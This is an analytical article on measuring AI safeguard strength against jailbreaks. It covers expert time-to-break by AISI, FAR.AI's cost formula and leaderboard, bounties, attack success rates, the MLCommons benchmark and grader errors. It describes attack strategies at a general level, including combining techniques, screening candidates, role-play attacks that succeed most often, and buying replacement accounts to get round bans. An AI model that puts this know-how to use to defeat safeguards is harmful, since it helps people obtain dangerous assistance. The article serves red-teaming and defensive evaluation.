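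By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. This honestly admits that the patches had removed particular jailbreaks without preventing AISI from finding new ones. Readers would learn more from the number of hours AISI needed in each round, because "often within hours" is consistent with very different results. If the time had risen from two hours to five to nine, for example, the repairs would have been making the system steadily harder to break, whereas if it had stayed at two, each repair would have made little difference.

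In the same card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That may well be true of ordinary traffic, where most people don't use a sophisticated jailbreak, but an expert might still need only an afternoon to jailbreak a safeguard that blocks ten times as much. OpenAI also said that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover them. That goal concerns attacker time, so AISI's hours are a more direct test of it than the amount of blocked activity.

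| System | Requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unnamed system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Expert applied a publicly known weakness |
| Second unnamed system, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Expert developed a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version |
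| GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round | OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, and AISI expected similar ones |

As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer post about attack times. In September, OpenAI named SecureBio and four private organisations as outside testers of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and didn't mention AISI. The four private teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI didn't say how many hours they worked, so nobody can use this result to put a bound on time-to-break.

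The criteria had also changed since July. For GPT-5.6, an attack counted as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then used harder tests to decide which attacks were most urgent. For Astra, a jailbreak qualified only if it got past OpenAI's policies and left the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. Astra may well be much harder to break than GPT-5.6, but the private teams' result alone doesn't show how much harder.

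### What changes the number

The time it takes to break a safeguard also depends on who is testing it. AISI times experts and expects that a novice would need far longer, so its seven hours is closer to the minimum time an attacker would need than to the typical time. Experts also vary, and someone who has studied jailbreaks for three years might differ by a factor of ten from someone who usually tests websites. Automation reduces the human hours an attack needs, so testers should report the software and computing power they used along with the time.

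Testers also bring techniques from earlier models. The private teams that tested GPT-5.6 had worked with OpenAI over many launches, and OpenAI noted that their tests are "not starting from scratch for each new model". Suppose a team spends 100 hours on one model, learns a technique that works, and adapts it to the next model in six. The recorded time for the second model will be six hours. A newcomer might need closer to 106, while an attacker who learns the technique from a friend might need six or fewer.

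If testers learn faster than safeguards improve, the measured attack time falls from one model to the next even though each safeguard is better than the last. One remedy is to run all the old attacks first, record which still work, and time the search for a new one separately. OpenAI did the first part for Astra when it reran previously reported cyber jailbreaks and found that none produced a working exploit that met its criteria. Its searches also uncovered new attacks, but it didn't publish how long they took to find.

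Access matters at least as much as experience. Ordinary attackers learn only that a request failed, and have to guess which layer stopped it and why. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, it could read the policy's exact wording, the reasoning of the model that reviews suspicious exchanges, and the classifiers' labels as they appeared, so it could see from every failed attempt what to change in the next one. OpenAI says that such privileged access makes jailbreaks easier to discover, but doesn't estimate by how much.

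Developers have good reason to give testers this help, because it exposes more weaknesses in less time, but the resulting times will understate how long an outsider would need. A developer could measure the difference by giving two equally skilled teams the same task, one with inside information and one with an ordinary account. OpenAI doesn't describe what access AISI had to GPT-5.5, so a reader can't tell whether "within hours" for GPT-5.6 means that its safeguards were weaker, or that the testers could see more and had already practised on GPT-5.5.

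Measured attacker time also depends on what counts as a successful jailbreak. OpenAI ran its best automatically discovered jailbreak for GPT-5.6 on a set of hacking tasks. The jailbroken model solved 83% of them with blocking turned off and 10% with the safeguards running. OpenAI then added protections that reduced the 10% to zero. After the 10% result, a tester who needed a jailbreak to work on any task would have stopped searching, while one who needed it to work on most tasks would have continued.

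### Many testers, one number

Reports are especially easy to misread when several teams attack the same safeguard. Suppose each team would need 40 hours on average to break it, with a constant chance of success per hour. If four teams work separately, the quickest will succeed after 10 hours on average and the slowest after about 83. The 40-hour average describes a single attacker, while the 10-hour average is the better guide to when the first of four attackers will get through. A developer that publishes only the quickest time should therefore say how many teams were trying.

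Time limits can distort the figure even more. If 100 testers each get ten hours with the same 40-hour safeguard, about 22 will succeed, taking 4.8 hours on average. That average leaves out the 78 people who ran out of time, so publishing it would make the safeguard look about eight times weaker than it is. The correct estimate is the total hours worked, including by those who failed, divided by the number of successes. Here that is about 885 hours divided by 22, or roughly 40 hours.

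The total should also include hours from tests that stop before producing a jailbreak. AISI's brief test of Fable 5 in June 2026 made progress towards a universal jailbreak but did not finish one, and leaving out those hours would make the safeguard look weaker. Stopping at the first success leaves a single measurement that could easily be several times too high or too low. Looking for a second and third jailbreak of a different kind makes the estimate steadier and shows the developer whether the first was a rare find.

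Calendar time is a poor measure of how long testers worked. The four private teams had access to GPT-5.6 from June 3 and tested it for more than a month. That could mean 50 hours of work or 2,000, depending on how many people each team assigned and what other work they had. UL avoids this problem by stopping the clock whenever its testers stop working on the safe. AISI reports its results in hours of expert effort, which is closer to UL's practice.

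### Bans during testing

OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 card that it may review accounts that reach certain risk levels, block more of their requests, or suspend them. It says that with GPT-6 Astra, riskier accounts also get a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests, so the safeguard can become stronger during an attack. OpenAI doesn't mention in its descriptions of AISI's tests whether any of these measures applied to the testers. If they didn't, the published hours underestimate how long real attackers would need, as would hours from a bounty without bans.

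The time that bans add to an attack depends mostly on how hard it is to get a new account. Suppose a jailbreak needs six hours of work and the developer bans the attacker after every half hour. The attacker will need 11 replacement accounts. If each takes two hours to set up, for example because the developer checks identity documents, the attack takes 28 hours instead of six. If the attacker can buy accounts in bulk for a few dollars each, the attack still takes about six hours.

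## How can safeguard strength be measured in money?

An attacker who buys accounts in bulk is spending money to save time. Attackers can make similar trades by hiring an expert, paying for more attempts or renting computers to search automatically. Measuring all of these in money makes them easier to compare. For example, seven hours of expert work at $200 an hour costs $1,400, while 40,000 automated attempts at nine cents each cost $3,600.

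FAR.AI uses this unit in its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* how the group arrived at its prices.

### How FAR.AI tested the models

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. Few of them work alone against current models, so the team combined them. A combination with all its details filled in is a "variant", and the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million variants. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer then built 500 more, favouring techniques that had worked in the past.

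The team tried these variants on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that are dangerous whatever the motive, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. AI graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied, stayed on the attacker's topic and contained enough of the harmful information listed for that request.

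Running every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The team used a three-stage funnel instead, applied separately to each combination of variant, model and domain:

1. Try the variant on 8 requests from the domain, and continue if at least half succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and continue if at least half succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and call it a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeed.

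The first stage removes most weak variants cheaply. A variant that works on 20% of requests has about a 6% chance of passing it, while one that works on 75% has about a 97% chance.

The graders made the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had wrongly credited 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score 67%. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the graders credited ten expert-built variants as universal in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of successes.

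### What random and expert attacks found

The table counts every variant that was universal in at least one domain. The last column divides FAR.AI's spending on the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
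| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, or about 12 times as many. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the rates were 46% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 26. Judged by random search, Gemini was three and a half times as hard to break as Grok, but for the expert it was less than twice as hard. The published prices cover only random search, so they overstate what a skilled attacker would pay for attempts.

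The expert and random search did best in the same domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective but didn't uncover new ones.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Google and xAI appear to defend biology more strongly than other domains. When the team sent plain requests with no jailbreak, Gemini's interface blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model generated anything, and Grok's blocked at least 80%. Neither interface blocked any cyber requests at that stage. Other defences can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface stopped almost none of the plain chemical requests, yet no variant was universal against it in that domain.

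In its publicity, FAR.AI claimed more than these results support. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every domain FAR.AI tested. The $58 is the average spending for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak was universal in biology. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said the most general jailbreak covered about four domains.

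The averages are also uncertain when successes are few. With 18 jailbreaks in 1,000 variants, a 95% interval for Gemini's success rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.8%. At the same total spending, the average cost per jailbreak could therefore be anywhere from about $180 to $440.

A separate test supports the top and bottom of the ranking. In *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026), F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own security leaderboard. Such rankings go out of date quickly, and the newer Grok 4.7 has since reached third place on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

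### The cost formula

Average spending describes what FAR.AI paid, but a real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what that attacker would spend on one model in one domain. In simplified notation, the formula is

cost = c × [k + s(K − k)] × (N / W) × R.

The price of one attempt is c, which depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on what the developer charges for it.

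The expression in square brackets is the average number of requests the attacker sends for each candidate jailbreak. The attacker screens every candidate with k requests, then runs the full test of K requests on the share s that passes. FAR.AI sets k at 8 and K at 103. With 103 requests, an attacker can distinguish a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the worse one and an 80% chance of accepting the better one.

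N / W is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through before finding one that works. N is the size of the pool, and W is the number of candidates expected to pass both the screen and the full test. W is lower than a simple count of jailbreaks because FAR.AI discounts unreliable ones. A candidate that worked on exactly 75% of requests adds a little over 1/3 to W, while one that worked on 90% adds almost 1.

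R corrects for near-duplicates. Ten working jailbreaks may be ten different ideas or one idea with ten sets of trimmings, and FAR.AI treats the model with ten separate weaknesses as cheaper to break. It measures the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. If n jailbreaks are equally reliable and their average overlap is ρ, the correction simplifies to

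R = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

R is 1 when the jailbreaks have nothing in common, and n when they are identical.

Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, the screen uses 8 requests and the full test uses 100. One candidate in ten passes the screen. Of the 1,000 candidates in the pool, 20 work reliably, and those 20 have an average overlap of 0.1.

- Each candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 92 = 17.2 attempts on average, which cost $0.86.
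- The attacker goes through 1,000 / 20 = 50 candidates, which brings the cost to $43.
- R is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which raises the cost to about $125.

An attacker who skipped the screen would make 100 attempts on every candidate and pay $725.

The correction for near-duplicates has a large effect and is the most debatable part of the formula. If 60 candidates worked instead of 20, with everything else the same, the uncorrected cost would fall from $43 to about $14. But R would rise to 6.9, so the corrected cost would fall only from $125 to about $99. An attacker drawing at random from this pool would pay about $14, because similar jailbreaks are just as easy to draw as different ones. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which may not contain the one idea that works. It also makes sense for a developer, who may be able to block 60 similar jailbreaks with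 one patch.

### Three prices for one weakness

FAR.AI's figures for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain show how much the result depends on the definition, even with the same model, attacks and answers. The group spent an average of $24 for each universal jailbreak it found. By the formula, an attacker would spend $206 to find one if they screened candidates first, and $954 if they gave every candidate the full test.

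| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini in every row, and neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol has a finite price in any domain. Timm and colleagues also varied the size of the screen from 1 request to 30. Grok was cheaper than Gemini at every setting, though its median cost across the five domains ranged from $122 to $323 and Gemini's from $285 to $979.

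The ranking of domains is less stable. FAR.AI's launch post called cyber Grok's weakest domain because of the $24 average. By the formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, and chemical weapons are the cheapest. This is probably because many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks resembled one another or barely met the threshold, which lowers the average spending but not the corrected cost. A developer repairing the weakest of these domains first would start with cyber if it used the average, but leave cyber until last if it used the formula.

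A reader who sees only "$24" or "$954" can't tell whether a safeguard is weak or just cheap to break under one definition of cost. Prices are useful for comparing models that one group tested in the same way, but much less useful for comparing results from different groups.

### What "more than $14,200" means

Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, it reports a cost of "more than $14,200". This lower bound is based on the rule of three, like the bound on bounty hours. If none of 1,000 random variants works, the true share of working variants is probably below about 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average, and the bound is the cost of trying them.

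FAR.AI gives the same bound for all five domains of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The bound depends on how much FAR.AI tested, so the matching figures don't show that these safeguards are equally strong. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 variants without success, the bound for the same safeguards would have been about $142,000.

The bound is also hard to reconcile with the other prices. Spread over 334 variants, $14,200 comes to about $42.50 each, or 41 cents an attempt if every variant gets the full test of 103 requests. Attempts on Grok cost about nine cents each at most, because finding 63 jailbreaks at $58 each implies total spending of about $3,700, and the first stage alone took 40,000 attempts. An attacker who screens first also wouldn't spend 103 attempts on a variant that fails after eight, yet the bound is the same with and without a screen.

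At nine cents an attempt and eight attempts per failed variant, going through 334 variants would cost about $240. The evidence on Grok's biology safeguard seems to support a minimum price of a few hundred dollars for an attacker who screens. Even at 41 cents an attempt, the same search would cost about $1,100 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These are rough estimates, but they affect FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost of breaking a model varies "over a hundredfold". That claim compares average spending of $58 with a bound of $14,200 from a different calculation. The same formula gives a minimum of $1,100 for the strongest models and a lowest price of $102 for Grok, which supports a gap of about elevenfold. The true gap may be far larger, since nobody knows how far the cost of breaking the strongest models exceeds the minimum.

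### Why AISI broke a model that FAR.AI could not

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, days after its release, and found no universal jailbreak. Before the release, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours.

One explanation is that the two groups used different attacks. FAR.AI used fixed variants and excluded adaptive attacks, which change according to how the model responds. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that adaptive attacks can be much more powerful, though they cost more in API fees, and that FAR.AI excluded them because it wanted a minimum standard that any model should meet. AISI's experts adapted their attacks as they went and had inside access to the safeguards.

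OpenAI also worked to fix the reported jailbreaks between the two tests. The fixes probably don't explain the whole difference, because AISI expected similar jailbreaks to remain and Gleave said FAR.AI's own experts can still find a universal jailbreak in the strongest models, given weeks of work. The results for the older GPT-5.5 show the same pattern, since FAR.AI found nothing with its variants, whereas AISI had broken an earlier configuration in six hours.

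An attacker who hires an expert could therefore pay less than the bound. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200 and two 40-hour weeks cost $16,000. "More than $14,200" is a minimum for someone who tries FAR.AI's variants at random, not for attackers in general.

Developers can search on a much larger scale. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. An attacker might need to spend less, because OpenAI was trying to find as many jailbreaks as possible and an attacker can stop at one.

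### Costs outside the formula

FAR.AI's prices cover only what the attacker pays for attempts. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, including its library of techniques, test requests and automatic graders. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without these tools, the prices show how hard the models are to break relative to one another, but not what an attack would cost. A beginner might spend weeks building equivalent tools, and that labour could easily cost more than the $206 search. Once someone publishes such tools, the next attacker can avoid most of this expense.

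Some attackers can also pay less than the formula suggests because they don't need a universal jailbreak. The team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, and Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once. For those 15, an attacker would pay only for a few API calls to get a harmful answer.

Bans add a cost that FAR.AI leaves out. Suppose an attack takes 2,000 attempts and the developer bans an account after every 100, so the attacker needs 20 accounts. If a reseller charges $5 for each, the accounts cost $100. If the developer requires a deposit of $100 per account and keeps it after a ban, they cost $2,000, far more than the $180 the attempts would cost at nine cents each. Gleave favours a minimum deposit of this kind because it makes replacement accounts expensive without requiring users to prove their identity. He considers bans weak at present because resellers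 make them easy to get around.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its prices alongside a pass-or-fail rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from the listed techniques reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Developers can meet it with defences that several companies already use and have described publicly. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard in July.

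The rule is designed so that failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide, which is strong evidence of weak safeguards. Passing shows only that a model resisted one family of fixed attacks, and AISI's results for GPT-5.6 show that this may be poor evidence that it would resist an expert. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

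The standard works better as a warning than as a target. Developers know which kinds of technique the test uses, so they can train their safeguards against those and pass without making the safeguards much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI plans to add techniques over time, which would limit this problem but make results from different versions harder to compare. A regulator would also need numbers for "reliably" and "easily discovered" before it could enforce the standard. The leaderboard's 75% threshold provides one of those numbers, but the standard sets no minimum price.

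### Prices set by a market

FAR.AI calculates its prices, but security researchers have proposed letting a market set them. In *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), the computer scientist Stuart Schechter suggested that software companies buy reports of flaws from competing testers. The company raises its reward until a tester reports a flaw, and the amount it pays measures how hard the product is to break. This method counts costs that FAR.AI's formula leaves out, because testers won't sell a report for less than their labour, tools and failed attempts are worth to them.

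An unclaimed reward gives a weak lower bound on the cost of breaking a safeguard. Nobody earned the full $15,000 that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak of its prototype classifiers, which suggests that the people who tried valued the work required at more than $15,000. But a tester who expected to need 1,000 hours would have been working for $15 an hour, with some risk that another participant would win first. Many of the best testers could earn more elsewhere and may never have started. A developer that reports an unclaimed bounty should therefore publish both the reward and the hours testers spent.

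In markets for software flaws, prices respond to how many flaws people can find. Zerodium, a company that bought and resold exploits (methods of breaking into devices), raised its top offer for an Android exploit to $2.5 million in 2019, above the $2 million it offered for an iPhone exploit. Its founder said sellers had flooded the market with iPhone exploits.

Prices also depend on demand. A spy agency may pay millions for access to phones because its targets carry them, so a high price can reflect how badly buyers want access rather than how hard it is to get. A jailbreak that helps with biological weapons might have very few buyers and sell for little, even if finding it took months. FAR.AI similarly says that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

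The price of a jailbreak also depends on how long it will work. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the strongest models to zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't know about. Someone who has one can use it quietly against a few targets, but heavy use attracts attention and leads to a patch. Developers can retrain a separate classifier much faster than the main model, so a jailbreak may lose its value within days of being noticed. If developers patch faster, buyers will pay less for each jailbreak even if it takes as long to find. A falling market price could therefore mean that jailbreaks have become easier to find or that they have become less useful. Readers could tell which only if the developer published its patching times.

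## What does a residual attack success rate tell the reader?

An attack success rate measures how often a safeguard fails, rather than how much time or money an attacker spends before it does. It is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack gets through under stated conditions. The rate is "residual" when testers measure it with the safeguards running, so it counts only what those safeguards miss.

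### What the rate counts

Suppose five testers attack a model with the same 100 harmful requests. Each tester brings two attack variants and tries each once on every request. Of the 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed. The testers could report any of four rates.

| Unit counted | Successes | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | How often a single attempt works |
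| Requests | 20 of 100 | 20% | How many harmful requests someone got answered |
| Attack variants | 3 of 10 | 30% | How many variants worked at least once |
| Users | 2 of 5 | 40% | How many attackers got at least one harmful answer |

All four rates are correct, so giving a figure of "5%" or "40%" without specifying which rate it is means little. A developer can measure the last rate in a red-teaming exercise but can hardly measure it on a live service, where it doesn't know which users are attackers.

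Real tests show gaps just as wide. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 variants of an attack that hides requests in a code. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the average variant succeeded on 2.69% of 100 harmful requests and the best on 17%, but 43% of the requests succeeded with at least one variant. Someone who reported only the best variant's result would therefore miss more than half of the vulnerable requests.

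### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, an attacker's chance of at least one success is about 10% over 10 tries, 63% over 100 and 99% over 500. To keep that chance to 1% over 100 tries, a developer would need to reduce p to about 0.01%.

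Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that trying each request only once can miss successes. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, without any jailbreak. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A strict AI grader counted no successes with one try per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 tries each. A success rate of 0.7% per try would be enough to produce the second result, and at that rate a single pass through the 50 requests would find no successes about 70% of the time.

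The formula assumes that every request is equally hard, which is rarely true. When requests differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into the formula overstates what repetition achieves. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average rate is 1%, and after 100 tries at each request the attacker still has answers to only 1% of them. If half of the requests have a 2% chance of working on each try and the other half have none, the average is also 1%, but 100 tries at each get answers to about 43% of them instead of the 63% the formula gives.

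These differences can be large. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a small open-weight model protected by each of seven safeguards in turn. The choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences when they predict the effect of many tries from a few. They give each request its own chance of success and estimate how those chances are spread. If S(n) is the share of requests that have succeeded within n tries, the share within a larger number N is approximately

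S(N) = 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^α.

When many requests are very hard, the exponent α is small and the success rate climbs slowly. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the method predicts that about 84% will succeed within 1,000 tries, whereas the simple formula predicts nearly 100%. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the rate at 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

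They also found that the attack that works better on the first try may not work better after repeated tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, an attack that makes small random changes to the text started with a lower success rate than another attack but overtook it within 15 tries. A ranking based on single tries would mislead a developer worried about attackers who keep trying.

Neither formula covers an attacker who learns from each refusal, which raises the chance of success, or a developer who bans the attacker partway through, which lowers it. A statistical guarantee can have the same gap. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a limit on the errors of an AI judge that screens prompts. It also plots the risk over repeated queries and states plainly that the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who retries.

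### The MLCommons benchmark

Carsten Maple, who led the study of 36 variants, is also lead author on a much larger test for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives the test's first full results.

The team tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. It sent each system the prompts as written, then again after transforming them with known jailbreak techniques. The team used twelve attacks but analysed eleven, because its automated grader couldn't handle one properly. Each test was a single message with no retries, so the rates measure the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

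A response counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave actionable help with it. Some unsafe responses would therefore be of no practical use to an attacker.

The systems gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain prompts and 18.65% of the jailbreak prompts. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap. The systems would have answered many of the successful jailbreak requests even without a jailbreak, so a reader who saw only the 18.65% might blame jailbreaks for all of it.

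| Hazard category | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, jailbreak prompts | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.9% | 20.5% | 11.6 |
| Privacy | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.9 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |
| All 11 categories | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 |

The largest gaps were in the two categories where the systems did best on plain prompts, so a low rate on plain prompts is poor evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. The rates on plain prompts are also imprecise, because each is based on only 24 prompts given to eight systems. The 1.6% rate for violent crimes, for example, is three responses out of 192.

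The average gap of 7.57 points describes few of the eight systems well. The three smaller ones, with at most 31 billion parameters, averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Results also varied by type of attack. Attacks that disguise the request's spelling or encoding drew unsafe responses less than 15% of the time, while attacks that wrap it in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate, 35.7%, so an attacker who knew this would start with role-play.

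The choice of prompts also affects the rates. The team kept only seed prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models in a screening round, then favoured those that most models had handled safely. It also tuned the attacks for high success on three models. These choices make the test demanding, so 11.08% doesn't estimate how often these systems would answer harmful requests from the public. The fall in the gap from 19.8 points in the 2025 version doesn't show that models have become safer either, because the systems, prompts, attacks and graders all changed.

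### Three systems that did better under attack

Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts than to plain ones. Maple, Yucel and colleagues offer several explanations, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The jailbreaks may have failed because the systems recognised their form and refused. This protects against known techniques, but such a system may also refuse harmless requests in the same form, and a jailbreak in a new form may get past it. A system may instead have failed to understand a disguised request and replied with something irrelevant. A more capable successor could understand the request and lose that protection. The grader could also have failed to decode a harmful answer and marked it as safe.

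Chance may also play a part. Each system's plain rate comes from 264 responses, so a rate near 11% has a margin of error of almost four percentage points. An error that large could turn a small positive gap into a negative one.

A follow-up test could send harmless requests in the same disguises. A system that answers correctly can interpret the disguise, one that refuses is reacting to the disguise itself, and one that replies with nonsense can't interpret it. MLCommons says it may test separately for refusals triggered by a prompt's form.

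A jailbreak can still work well against a system with a negative gap. Suppose a system gives unsafe responses to 12% of plain prompts, 60% of prompts that use one attack, and 5% of prompts for each of ten other attacks. Its average under attack is 10%, so its gap is minus two points, but an attacker who picks the right technique succeeds on most prompts.

### Errors by the graders

Testers can't read hundreds of thousands of answers by hand, so most rely on software graders to decide which ones count as successes. The choice of grader can change the result greatly. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. The success rate was 96.0% under a grader that only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% under a strict AI grader. For one model, 31 of the 50 final answers merely translated the request back into English.

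Graders make two kinds of error. A false positive credits an attack that failed, and a false negative misses one that worked. If f is the false-positive rate, g the false-negative rate and t the true success rate, the measured rate m is

m = t(1 − g) + (1 − t)f,

and solving for the true rate gives

t = (m − f) / (1 − f − g).

The graders that Timm and colleagues used at FAR.AI counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes (f) and 23.6% of successful attacks as failures (g). At those error rates, a measured success rate of 30% implies a true rate of about 37%, but a measured 3% implies only about 1%. These graders understate true success rates above about 9% and overstate those below it, so they may make strong safeguards look worse than they are and weak safeguards look better.

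Repeated tries make false positives far more damaging. If a model never gave a harmful answer but the grader marked a random 2.3% of its responses as harmful, about 90% of requests would show at least one apparent success after 100 tries. Real grading errors are less random, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of the same effect. It may account for some of the successes in their own test of 100 tries.

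On a set of 859 human-labeled responses separate from the benchmark, the MLCommons graders missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the graders would then flag 37.9% of even a perfectly safe system's responses, about twice the 18.65% that MLCommons reported under attack. The separate set probably contained more difficult cases. Readers therefore can't use its error rates to correct the published rates, and MLCommons itself warns against reading the published rates as precise.

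The Resilience Gap has the same problem. Responses to jailbreak prompts are harder to grade than responses to plain ones, so extra false positives under attack could account for part of the 7.57 points. Extra misses would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

Graders can also refuse to judge harmful text, since many are AI models with refusal training. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the main grader refused on 240 of 8,003 responses. Of these, 197 came from the strongest attack, and a second grader judged 152 of them to be successes. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most safeguards. Testers can publish a range instead. Without any safeguard, for example, the attack's success rate was 66% if every refusal counted as a failure and 75% if every refusal counted as a success.

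One of the researchers also labelled 618 of the responses by hand, most of them difficult cases, and counted 494 successes where the automated graders had counted 402. So the automated rates in this study were probably too low, although a single human judge can also be wrong.

### Are the answers any use?

An answer can comply with a request and still be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. Checking the accuracy of bomb instructions is difficult, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%.

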